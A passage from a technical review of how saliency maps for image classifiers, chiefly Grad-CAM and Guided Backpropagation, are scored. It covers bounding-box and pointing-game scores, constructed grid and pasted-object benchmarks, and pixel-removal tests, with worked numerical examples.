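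Boxes also include background. A round object fills only 79% of the square around it, and a thin diagonal one, such as a snake, may fill much less. Any part of the map that falls on background inside the box still counts as correct. This probably helps a coarse map that spills over the edge of the object more than it helps a fine map that follows the edge.

The usual remedy is a mask, a reference region that follows the object's outline pixel by pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes a new family of saliency methods and tests it against older ones, used masks for this reason. Grad-CAM still did better than the ordinary gradient. On VGG-16, 55.7% of the Grad-CAM map's total fell inside the mask, compared with 52.2% for the gradient, and on ResNet-50 the figures were 66.4% and 48.1%. There are no box scores for the same pictures, so the results don't show how much boxes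 would have added to Grad-CAM's lead. Masks also take more work to draw than boxes, and many datasets don't have them.

### Blobs and outlines

Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a handicap on small objects. Suppose a square object exactly fills a block of cells, and Grad-CAM gives those cells a value of 1 and all the others 0. No map on that grid could describe the object better. Bilinear interpolation then blurs its edges, so a low threshold produces a box that is too big. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the IoU of that box with the true one would be:

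| Width of object | 7 by 7 grid, threshold 15% | 14 by 14 grid, threshold 15% | Either grid, threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 160 pixels | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

In the top left case, the object fills a single cell. The enlarged map falls from 1 at the centre of the cell to 0 at a distance of 32 pixels, reaching 0.15 at 27.2 pixels. The box is therefore 54.4 pixels wide, and the IoU is 32² / 54.4², or 0.35. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5, this ideal map fails on the coarser grid and passes on the finer one. With a threshold of 50%, the box would match the object exactly on both grids.

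Guided Backpropagation has a different problem, because it tends to draw edges and leave the inside of the object empty. Suppose its map traces a square object 100 pixels wide with a line three pixels thick and marks nothing else. The scores depend on whether the line has gaps:

| Score | Unbroken outline | Outline with gaps at the corners |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Energy pointing game | 1.0 | 1.0 |
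| IoU of the mask | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| IoU of the box around the largest segment | 1.0 | 0.03 |

A person would probably say that both maps had found the object. The guided map's mask has a low IoU because most of the object is blank. Its box-drawing score is low because the gaps split the square's outline into four separate segments, and the program draws its box around only one of them. A filled blob in the same place would do well on all four scores. IoU and box drawing therefore favour filled shapes, while the two pointing games do not penalise hollow ones. Blurring the guided map before scoring would close the gaps, but somebody would have to choose the amount of blur.

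### Ties for the highest point

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest point, but in some maps many pixels share the highest value. LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and give every pixel in a patch the same value. With VGG-16, their maps typically had over 1,000 pixels tied for the maximum.

Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the reference region. A large patch can score a hit by touching the edge of the object. By the same rule, a completely blank map would always score a hit, because all of its pixels are tied. *Playing the Network Backward* measured the effect by rescoring every map in two other ways. One drew a single pixel at random from those tied for the maximum. The other averaged each map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, so that all the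 maps had the same resolution of 14 by 14 cells. These are some of the results for VGG-16:

| Method | Any tied pixel can score | One tied pixel, drawn at random | After averaging over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.972 | 0.826 | 0.899 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.954 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.924 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.915 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.812 |
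| LRP-γ | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.908 |

LIME came first of 15 methods and settings under the Quantus rule and eighth after the averaging. LRP-γ, which passes the class score back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed, rose from last place to joint fifth. Most methods score higher in the final column partly because the target became easier. The highest point is now a whole cell of 256 pixels, any of which can score, so figures in that column can be compared fairly only with each other.

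The tie rule made almost no difference to Grad-CAM because, although its grid is coarse, bilinear interpolation blends the cells and usually leaves the enlarged map with a single highest pixel. Resolution mattered more in the comparison with SmoothGrad, which takes the mean of the ordinary gradient over many noisy copies of the picture and produces maps as fine as the gradient's. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM led SmoothGrad by 4.8 points under the Quantus rule and by 0.5 after the averaging. On ResNet-50, the lead shrank from 8.4 points to 4.0. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over SmoothGrad therefore came from comparing a smooth map with a fine one. Its lead over the ordinary gradient grew slightly, from 9.2 points to 10.8 on VGG-16 and from 31.7 to 32.9 on ResNet-50.

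This test did not include Guided Backpropagation. Its maps are as fine as those of the other two pixel-level methods but less noisy than the ordinary gradient's, so its score after averaging could resemble either method's. Averaging Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation over the same cells would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does this, resolution may explain part of the gap that Fong and colleagues found. Another remedy is to compare methods at the same layer of the network, so that they all start from the same grid.

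Ties can also lower a score. Trędowicz and colleagues tested whether each map's highest-scoring frame fell within the correct step of an instructional video. A randomly chosen frame did so in about half of the clips, but the central blob's top frame did so in only 7.3%. The blob is identical in every frame, so all the frames tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first frame, that would explain the low figure, because the correct step has often not begun by then.

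### Thresholds and tuning

A fixed threshold favours maps with a particular spread of values. Suppose a map gives every pixel of an object a value of 1, except for one pixel with a value of 10. A threshold of 15% of the maximum is 1.5, which removes everything but that pixel. If that pixel also had a value of 1, the threshold would be 0.15 and would keep the whole object. Averaging and smoothing make such spikes less likely, which should help Grad-CAM. Real maps do differ in how concentrated their values are. In the clips that Trędowicz and colleagues used for the table above, half of the total value in a Layer-CAM map lay in 17.6% of the cells, compared with 10.8% for Integrated Gradients.

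Choe and colleagues show how this can make newer methods look better than they are. In a picture of a duck, the map from class activation mapping peaked sharply on the face. Two later methods hide parts of the picture, or the network's strongest features, during training to make the network use more of the object. Their maps spread over the duck's body. At a fixed threshold, a spread-out map produces a bigger box, which looks like better localisation. When each method had its own best threshold, the boxes were about equally good.

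Where masks are available, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using pixel average precision. Precision is the share of the kept pixels that lie in the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that has been kept. The threshold starts at the top and moves down, and each step adds the precision at that step multiplied by the gain in recall. The toy maps from the previous section can illustrate this, if the four central cells are the mask:

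| Map | Threshold | Precision | Gain in recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Map A scores 1 and Map B scores 0.625. On a single picture, only the order of the values affects these scores, so subtracting the minimum from Map A leaves its score at 1, even though the same subtraction raised its IoU from 0.25 to 1.0 at the 15% threshold.

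Many methods have other settings too, and researchers often use annotated pictures to choose them. Choe and colleagues found one paper that picked its threshold after looking at a few results, and others that tried settings on the test pictures. To see how much the settings mattered, they trained each method with 30 random combinations of settings. On the bird pictures, the standard deviation of the scores was 11.9 points for one method and 9.8 for another, and about two-thirds of the combinations scored worse than the central blob. A good published score may therefore result as much from the search for settings as from the method.

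*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* tested localisation without this help. Localisation became significantly worse when only class labels guided the choice of model and the threshold came from the image itself. Automatically generated boxes restored it to about the level reached with hand-drawn ones. They save labour, but they are still meant to surround objects, so they don't help when a classifier uses the background.

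Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation have few settings, which puts them at a disadvantage against methods that can be tuned to fit the score. *Playing the Network Backward* tried 672 settings of its main new method on a vision transformer, 15 of LRP-γ and one of the ordinary gradient, and chose between them using 50 pictures with masks. The new method kept its lead in localisation on PASCAL VOC without further tuning, even though its rivals were tuned again there, so the search had not just fitted those 50 pictures. A comparison should still report how many settings it tried for each method.

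There is also no neutral way to weigh a map that is too big against one that is too small. A map that covers exactly half of the object and no background has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a map that covers the whole object and an equal area of background. But in Zhao, Li and Berger's *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023), participants who judged whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with objects were more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. The threshold with the best IoU may therefore give a smaller region than people would choose.

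### When the classifier uses the background

Even without these biases, a box score could not distinguish a bad map from a classifier that relies on the wrong thing, which is also the problem with the chest X-ray benchmark. For example, one method might always show exactly what the classifier used, while another always outlines the object.

| Method | Classifier uses the object | Classifier uses the background |
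|---|---|---|
| Shows what the classifier used | high box score | low box score |
| Always outlines the object | high box score | high box score |

The second method has the better average, but it would be useless for discovering that a classifier relies on the background. An object detector used as a saliency map would have the same advantage.

An experiment by Choe and colleagues comes close to this case. They trained a separate network to distinguish foreground from background, using a few annotated pictures per class and no information from the classifier. Its boxes were correct on 66.3% of ImageNet pictures and 92.0% of bird pictures, compared with 63.5% and 68.8% for class activation mapping. They wanted to show that annotated pictures may be more useful for training than for tuning. But the result is also a warning to anyone who wants to explain a classifier, because a map made without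 the classifier scored higher than one computed from it.

A score can also change because the classifier has changed. In the earlier duck example, an accurate map ranked the water (60%) above the feet (40%). Choe and colleagues suggest adding training pictures that show the same background without the object. If 60 of 100 water patches come from pictures of ducks, adding 100 patches from lakes without ducks lowers the share to 60 of 200, or 30%. An accurate map would then rank the feet above the water, and the localisation score would rise even though the method that makes the maps is the same.

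Choe and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the poor results on birds. Every picture in that collection contains a bird, so a classifier can use only the parts that distinguish one species from another. A map that marked only those parts would correctly show what the classifier used but still get a low IoU.

Tuning a method for localisation can therefore make its maps less faithful. The new method in *Playing the Network Backward* has a setting, called temperature, that controls how widely the map spreads. At a temperature of 0.3, 72.3% of the map's total fell inside the object's mask, compared with 46.1% at a temperature of 1. The wider maps also marked surroundings that, according to the paper, the network had used. The method did best in a pixel-removal test at a temperature of 0.7, where 55.6% of the total fell inside the mask. If that test is a reasonable guide to faithfulness,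 the maps with the best localisation left out evidence the classifier used.

Box scores are fair when the classifier really does use the object. If a network recognises ducks by their bodies, a map that highlights the water is wrong and deserves a low score. But accurate classification is not enough to show that the network uses the ducks' bodies, since a classifier that relied on water would also be right about most pictures of ducks.

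Testing whether a classifier relies only on the object takes at least two checks. The first is to put the object on many different backgrounds and see whether the classifier still recognises it. The second is to remove the object, keep the background, and see whether the class score drops sharply. The first check is not enough by itself, because a classifier that outputs "duck" for any picture containing a duck or a lake would still recognise a duck in a car park. Only the picture of the empty lake would show that it also uses water. Edited pictures may look unlike anything in the training data, so it would help to include real photographs of ducks on land and lakes without ducks.

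These checks describe the classifier's average behaviour, and it may still use the background in a particular picture. Fong and colleagues' method could check pictures individually by searching for the region of a given size that keeps the class score highest when everything else is blurred. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the picture sharp gave a higher score than the whole picture did. Blurring only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. If the region found lies on the porcupine, a box around the animal is a fair reference for this picture. But anyone who runs the search on every picture could compare the saliency maps with the regions it finds, without the boxes.

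Even a classifier that passes every check may use only part of the object, such as the duck's head. An accurate map would still score well on the pointing game and the energy score, because the head is inside the box. Its IoU would be lower because the map doesn't cover the whole duck.

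## Tests in which the relevant region is fixed by construction

Researchers can avoid the doubts about bounding boxes by building the images themselves, or by altering the classifier, so that they know in advance which pixels could have affected the classifier's output. They can then score a map without annotators, and a low score is harder to attribute to the classifier.

### The grid pointing game

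Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, tiled photographs of different classes into a grid. The tester chooses one of the classes, makes a map for it, and measures how much of the map's positive total falls in the right tile:

grid score = (sum of positive values in the right tile) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid)

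Suppose one tile of a two-by-two grid contains a cat, and the map for "cat" sums to 6 in that tile and to 2, 1 and 1 in the others. The score is 6/10, or 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and a map spread evenly over n by n tiles scores 1/n², which is 0.25 here. This chance level is the same for every picture, whereas in the energy pointing game it depends on the size of the box.

Böhle and colleagues used three-by-three grids, where the chance score is 0.11. They filled them with the photographs that the network classified most confidently, because a map can be expected to highlight a tile only if the network recognises that tile's photograph when it is shown alone.

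If each tile is the target in turn, a map that does not depend on the class scores exactly 0.25 on average. For example, if the map's totals in the four tiles were 6, 2, 1 and 1 whichever class the tester chose, the four scores would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Guided Backpropagation produces a fine line drawing of all four photographs that hardly changes with the class, so its average score cannot be much better than chance.

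The grid does not guarantee that the network uses only the right tile. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give the example of a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly when shown it alone, but the dogs look alike in some respects, so the second dog can raise the score for the first dog's breed. When the researchers covered parts of the grid and recorded how that score changed, the resulting map marked both dogs. The map may accurately show what the network did, but it counts as a mistake in the grid score.

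### Cutting the connections between tiles

Rao and colleagues removed this doubt by changing the network. In their DiFull test (for "fully disconnect"), each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the layers that compute class scores. The score for the top-left photograph then depends only on the top-left tile, so anything a map for that score marks in another tile is certainly wrong.

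DiFull leaves the pictures unchanged and removes the path from the other tiles to the score, so those tiles cannot influence it. Blanking them out would not achieve this, because a network can react to the shape and position of a blank patch.

DiPart is a partial version that separates the tiles only in the final layers. The whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, so units near a border can still receive a little input from the next tile, but the influence of other tiles is limited. This setup is closer to how an ordinary network works. Most methods scored about the same on both tests.

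In both tests, the photographs in the top-left and bottom-right corners belong to the same class, but only one of them can affect the score under test. A method that marks anything resembling the class will wrongly mark both.

DiFull cannot check whether a saliency map highlights the correct pixels inside the right tile. It is also a very easy test for methods that pass gradients back to the pixels. The output has no connection to the other tiles, so its gradient there is exactly zero, even if the network has random weights. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a high DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

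### Opposite results for the two methods

Rao and colleagues ran the tests on VGG19 and ResNet-152, using ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They made 2,000 maps per method for each test. For the grid pointing game, these came from all four tiles of 500 grids, and for DiFull and DiPart from the two same-class corners of 1,000 grids. They present the scores as box plots and describe the main patterns in words:

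| Method and usual layer | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last convolutional layer | locates the right tile well | also marks the disconnected tile of the same class |
| Guided Backpropagation, pixels | little better than an even spread | near-perfect |
| Ordinary gradient, pixels | little better than an even spread | near-perfect |

The two tests therefore rank Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation in opposite orders. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022), found the same pattern on the smaller networks VGG11 and ResNet-18.

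Grad-CAM's mistake comes from averaging the gradients over each feature map. Suppose a feature map has one cell per tile and responds equally to two cats, but only the top-left cat is connected to the score:

| Tile | Activation | Gradient | Average gradient × activation | Own gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (connected cat) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
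| Bottom right (disconnected cat) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is correctly zero at the second cat. Grad-CAM replaces the four gradients with their average, 0.25, and multiplies every activation by it, so both cats get a value of 1 and the DiFull score is 0.5. Layer-CAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as in the last column, and would score 1. Layer-CAM also avoided Grad-CAM's mistake in the experiments.

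How much this matters depends on the network. In an unaltered ResNet-152, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing. Both cats would raise the score, and Grad-CAM would correctly mark both. The error appears only because DiFull cuts one of them off from the score. VGG19 has fully connected layers above its feature maps, so it can treat positions differently even when unaltered, and averaging could mislead. Rao and colleagues suggest the problem could matter in practice when a classifier has learned to rely on one fixed part of the picture.

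### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM may also do well on the grid pointing game because its task is easier. It usually explains only the few steps above the last convolutional layer, while Guided Backpropagation explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues argue that comparing their results directly is unfair.

They remedy this by applying every method at the same layers, namely the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. A tester can apply any method at an inner layer by treating that layer's activations as the input, making a map of them, and enlarging the map to the size of the picture.

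At the last convolutional layer, three other methods did about as well as Grad-CAM on the grid pointing game: Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient (which multiplies each input value by its gradient) and Occlusion (which covers small parts of the input and records the change in the model's score). When Grad-CAM was applied to the pixels, its typical score in the game fell below 0.25, the score of an evenly spread map. Much of its apparent advantage over these three methods therefore came from the choice of layer.

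For some networks, this agreement follows from the formulas. In the first toy network above, Grad-CAM's weighted sums were 2, 0, 0 and −2 before the final ReLU. If every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, Input×Gradient at that layer gives the same sums. The grid score counts only positive values, so the two methods must score the same, apart from small effects of enlarging the maps. Integrated Gradients also gives these sums if its path starts from zero, because the steps above that layer are linear. This applies to ResNet-152, but VGG19 has ReLUs above its last convolutional layer, so the agreement there is an experimental result.

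Guided Backpropagation still performed worse than Grad-CAM. On VGG19, its maps at the last convolutional layer were very noisy and only slightly concentrated in the right tile. They had a checkerboard pattern because the max-pooling layer that follows keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so only that activation receives a signal during the backward pass.

On the five other networks without VGG's design, including ResNet-152, there are no ReLUs above this layer for the guided rule to change, so the method gives the ordinary gradient. That gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so the guided map at this layer was flat and scored no better than chance. Input×Gradient avoids this problem because it multiplies the gradient by the activations, which show where the filters responded.

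Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation usually explain different amounts of the network, so the fairness argument applies to them. But the finding that differences vanish does not hold for this pair. A large gap remains when both are applied at the last layer, and neither reliably finds the right tile when both are applied at the pixels.

Blurring is another way to make fine maps comparable with coarse ones. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients, and with a wide enough blur these maps beat Grad-CAM on the grid pointing game. The two methods also tended more to succeed and fail on the same pictures, as the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. This supports the earlier evidence from *Playing the Network Backward* that resolution accounts for part of Grad-CAM's lead over some pixel-level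 methods.

The study did not try blurring the guided maps. It would probably help less, because blurring cannot make a map depend on the class.

### Same predictions, different grid scores

Even when the relevant tile is fixed, the score depends on the model's final layer as well as the saliency method. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) constructed two final layers that give identical class probabilities for every picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a grid score of 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

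This is possible because classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 12 and 10. Adding the same weights to every class therefore leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the score that a saliency method explains. Grad-CAM also starts from the score before softmax, so the same change could alter its maps.

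Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Gairola and colleagues trained only the final layer of a network, once with the usual loss function and once with binary cross-entropy, which assesses each class separately and so penalises a shift in all the scores. On a ResNet-50 first trained on unlabelled pictures with a method called DINO, switching to binary cross-entropy raised LRP's grid score from 52% to 92%. Grad-CAM, however, improved consistently only on B-cos networks, a type designed to be easier to interpret.

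Retraining one layer could therefore change the result of a comparison between LRP and Grad-CAM. The tests did not include Guided Backpropagation. A fair grid comparison should at least use the same trained classifier for every method, and preferably several classifiers trained with different losses.

### Pasted objects and drawn shapes

Another approach is to add something to the pictures and control whether it helps the classifier. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which introduced the BAM benchmark. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared equally often in every kind of scene. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

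They checked that the two classifiers really used different parts of the pictures:

| Test pictures | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the object is essential to the object classifier and almost irrelevant to the scene classifier. A good saliency method should therefore give the object much higher values when explaining the object classifier. Yang and Kim measured this by averaging the map values on the object for each classifier and subtracting the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of all the saliency methods they tested.

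They also varied the importance of a pasted dog in steps. In the first training set, the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, so it was a strong clue to the scene. In others, it appeared in more kinds of scene, and in the last it appeared in all ten, so it was no clue. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the classifier trained on the first set, but only from 95% to 93% for the one trained on the last.

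Grad-CAM's values on the dog closely followed these falls in accuracy. The guided maps hardly changed, and the edges of the dog remained visible throughout. This is probably the most direct evidence from constructed pictures about how the two methods compare, because the pictures were the same and only the dog's importance to the classifier differed.

Two further measurements tested for false positives, meaning high values on something that matters little. The first compared the same region of a scene with and without the pasted object. The object is less useful to the scene classifier than the scenery it covers, so the region's value should be lower when the object is there. Grad-CAM and the ordinary gradient passed this test most often.

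For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the dog's pixels until adding the dog barely changed any class score. They then checked whether the map's average value in that region changed by more than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the ordinary gradient gave the dog much higher values in over 80% of pictures. The dog stood out clearly in the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

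This last measurement is less convincing than the others. An unchanged score does not prove that the network ignores the dog, because one part of the dog could raise the score while another lowers it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only positive map values, so an accurate map could highlight the part that raises the score and leave out the part that lowers it. The ordinary gradient did well on both false-positive measurements but showed little difference between the object and scene classifiers, so even within one benchmark the ranking of methods depends on the measurement.

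*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that uses drawn shapes instead of pasted photographs. The images show circles, squares and triangles, either filled or hollow, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape could indicate the class. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time, so they must have used the shapes. The researchers compared each map with the shape's pixels using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two patterns match and 0 when they do not overlap.

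Even when a test's design settles whether the background matters, it does not show which pixels of the shape the network used. A network could recognise a filled triangle from its corners and ignore its middle. If the corners cover a tenth of the triangle, a map that marks them evenly and nothing else has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 (√0.1) with the full triangle, although it may be completely accurate. For hollow shapes, the reference region is an outline, which should suit a method that draws edges.

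### Visual salience and the watermark experiment

Planted objects tend to be easy to see, so a method might find them without reflecting the classifier. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe built image tasks with known informative features and found that popular methods often did no better than random maps or simple edge detectors. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested directly whether maps respond to how informative a feature is or to how much it stands out.

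One study trained small convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it did not help. In the third, none of the training pictures had the watermark.

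The networks from the first condition had learned to use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 when the watermark remained a clue but fell to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on cats and dogs. Networks from the second condition scored about 0.89 either way.

The maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average map value on the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was typically about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, however the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while its role in training, as a clue or a balanced distraction, explained only 2% to 3%.

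An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, behaved much like the saliency methods. The researchers then reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark lower values than the same area without it. These two methods were evidently sensitive to the raw pixel numbers.

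Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. Of their five methods, the deconvolutional network is the most similar to Guided Backpropagation, since both drop negative signals during the backward pass. It kept marking the watermark after the brightness coding was reversed, as a method that responds to edges would. Guided Backpropagation may behave similarly, especially given that the dog stayed visible in Yang and Kim's maps. Grad-CAM is harder to predict because it works from the last feature maps rather than from pixel values.

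The experiment also does not prove that these maps are unfaithful. A network may need to process a meaningless watermark to discount it, and a faithful map could then mark it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they distinguish features a model uses from features that are informative about the label. The networks trained without watermarks were also somewhat less accurate on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected their outputs.

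These explanations account less well for the comparison between the first two conditions. One group of networks relied on the watermark and the other did not, yet their maps were nearly the same. Someone using the maps to detect a shortcut would have flagged both groups.

### How far the results carry over to natural images

Yang and Kim accept that a method can pass their tests and still fail on ordinary photographs. But they argue that a method that fails their tests will probably fail on ordinary photographs too, because their pictures are simpler.

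That argument is persuasive for Guided Backpropagation. The method did not reflect a large change in the dog's importance, and Nie and colleagues had already found the same insensitivity to the class on unedited ImageNet photographs and offered a theory to explain it. The argument is weaker for Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull, because cutting the connections can create a difficulty that was absent from the original network.

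Grad-CAM's successes also call for some caution, because the tiles and pasted objects are large, which suits a coarse map. On ResNet-152, each tile in the two-by-two grids covers 7 by 7 cells of the last feature maps, so Grad-CAM can find the right tile without showing which part of the photograph mattered. The pasted objects in BAM were between a third and a half the size of the scene. Neither test shows that Grad-CAM would find a small lesion on an X-ray.

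The grids also contain only photographs that the network classified with near certainty. People often want an explanation when a classifier is unsure or wrong, and the maps may behave differently in those cases.

More generally, a map that merely follows bright areas or sharp edges will often look right, because in many photographs the object that determines the class also stands out from its surroundings. The same problem arises in a benchmark with a conspicuous planted cue. Clark and colleagues recommend cues that blend into the background. Another good safeguard is to compare two classifiers on the same pictures, as Yang and Kim did, because the cue is equally visible in both cases and only its importance changes.

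Such comparisons require training classifiers for the purpose. They can show that a method tends to respond to what a network has learned, but they don't help a hospital check one map from its own X-ray classifier, because the hospital has no second classifier that differs from its own in a known way.

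## Tests that remove or restore pixels

A pixel-removal test covers the parts of an image that a map ranks highest, step by step, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. It needs no second classifier or annotated boxes, so a hospital could use it to check a single map from its own X-ray classifier. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two best-known versions, Deletion and Insertion, partly because box scores penalise a map for marking the background even when the classifier relied on it.

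### Deletion and Insertion

Deletion has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Record the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

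If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability drops early and the area is small. Here are two maps of the same picture, with a quarter of the pixels removed at each step:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Second map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5375 |

The area for the first map is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.3125. It is smaller than the second map's area, so the first map is better.

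Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The probability should rise early, so a large area under the probability curve is good. Insertion is closely related to tests that remove the lowest-ranked pixels first, because with the same fill both produce the same pictures in opposite order.

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on Deletion and 0.677 on Insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, which hides random parts of the picture and records the class probability, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727. They did not test Guided Backpropagation.

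### Fill, step size and coarseness

A program that removes a pixel from an image has to put something in its place. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the replacement can create false evidence. If the restored region on a plain canvas is oval, for example, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas, which has no sharp borders, for Insertion. They kept a constant fill for Deletion because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch.

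Later papers use other fills. *FRInGe* (2026) uses blur for both tests, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fixes a mean-colour fill in advance, then repeats the test with blur to check whether the result holds.

The choice of fill can change the ranking of methods considerably. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine methods, including Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, with black, white and two kinds of random fill. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was below 0.2 for some pairs of fills when the test removed individual pixels, but stayed above 0.85 when it removed small square patches. Removing patches therefore seems more reliable,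 but it also averages away the fine detail that distinguishes Guided Backpropagation from Grad-CAM.

Step sizes and stopping points vary too. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at each step and continues to the end. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Stopping early can reverse a result when two curves cross:

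| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area, full test | Average, first 25% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| Map D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.7 |

Map D does best on the full test, but Map C does best if the test stops after the first step. Evaluators must also choose whether to track the class that the model predicted or the correct one, a choice that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) raises in a case study of breast MRI. The two classes differ whenever the model is wrong, which is often when people want an explanation.

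The coarseness of the map matters most for comparing Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of a single method and found that sharper maps did better on Deletion and more spread-out maps did better on Insertion. The same pattern appears between methods in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). These are some of its ImageNet scores:

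| Method | Kind of map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | fine | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | fine | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| RISE | smooth | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| XRAI | regions | 0.086 | 0.40 |

The two fine-grained methods win on Deletion and lose on Insertion. A likely reason is that scattered black pixels disrupt a classifier more than the amount they hide would suggest, while a connected region is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. Deletion should therefore favour Guided Backpropagation and Insertion should favour Grad-CAM, regardless of which is more faithful. Stassin and colleagues recommend pixel-removal scores only for comparing methods with similar maps, because sparse, fine-grained maps will usually beat the others. That advice excludes comparing Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, because their maps are very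 different.

### Pictures unlike the training data

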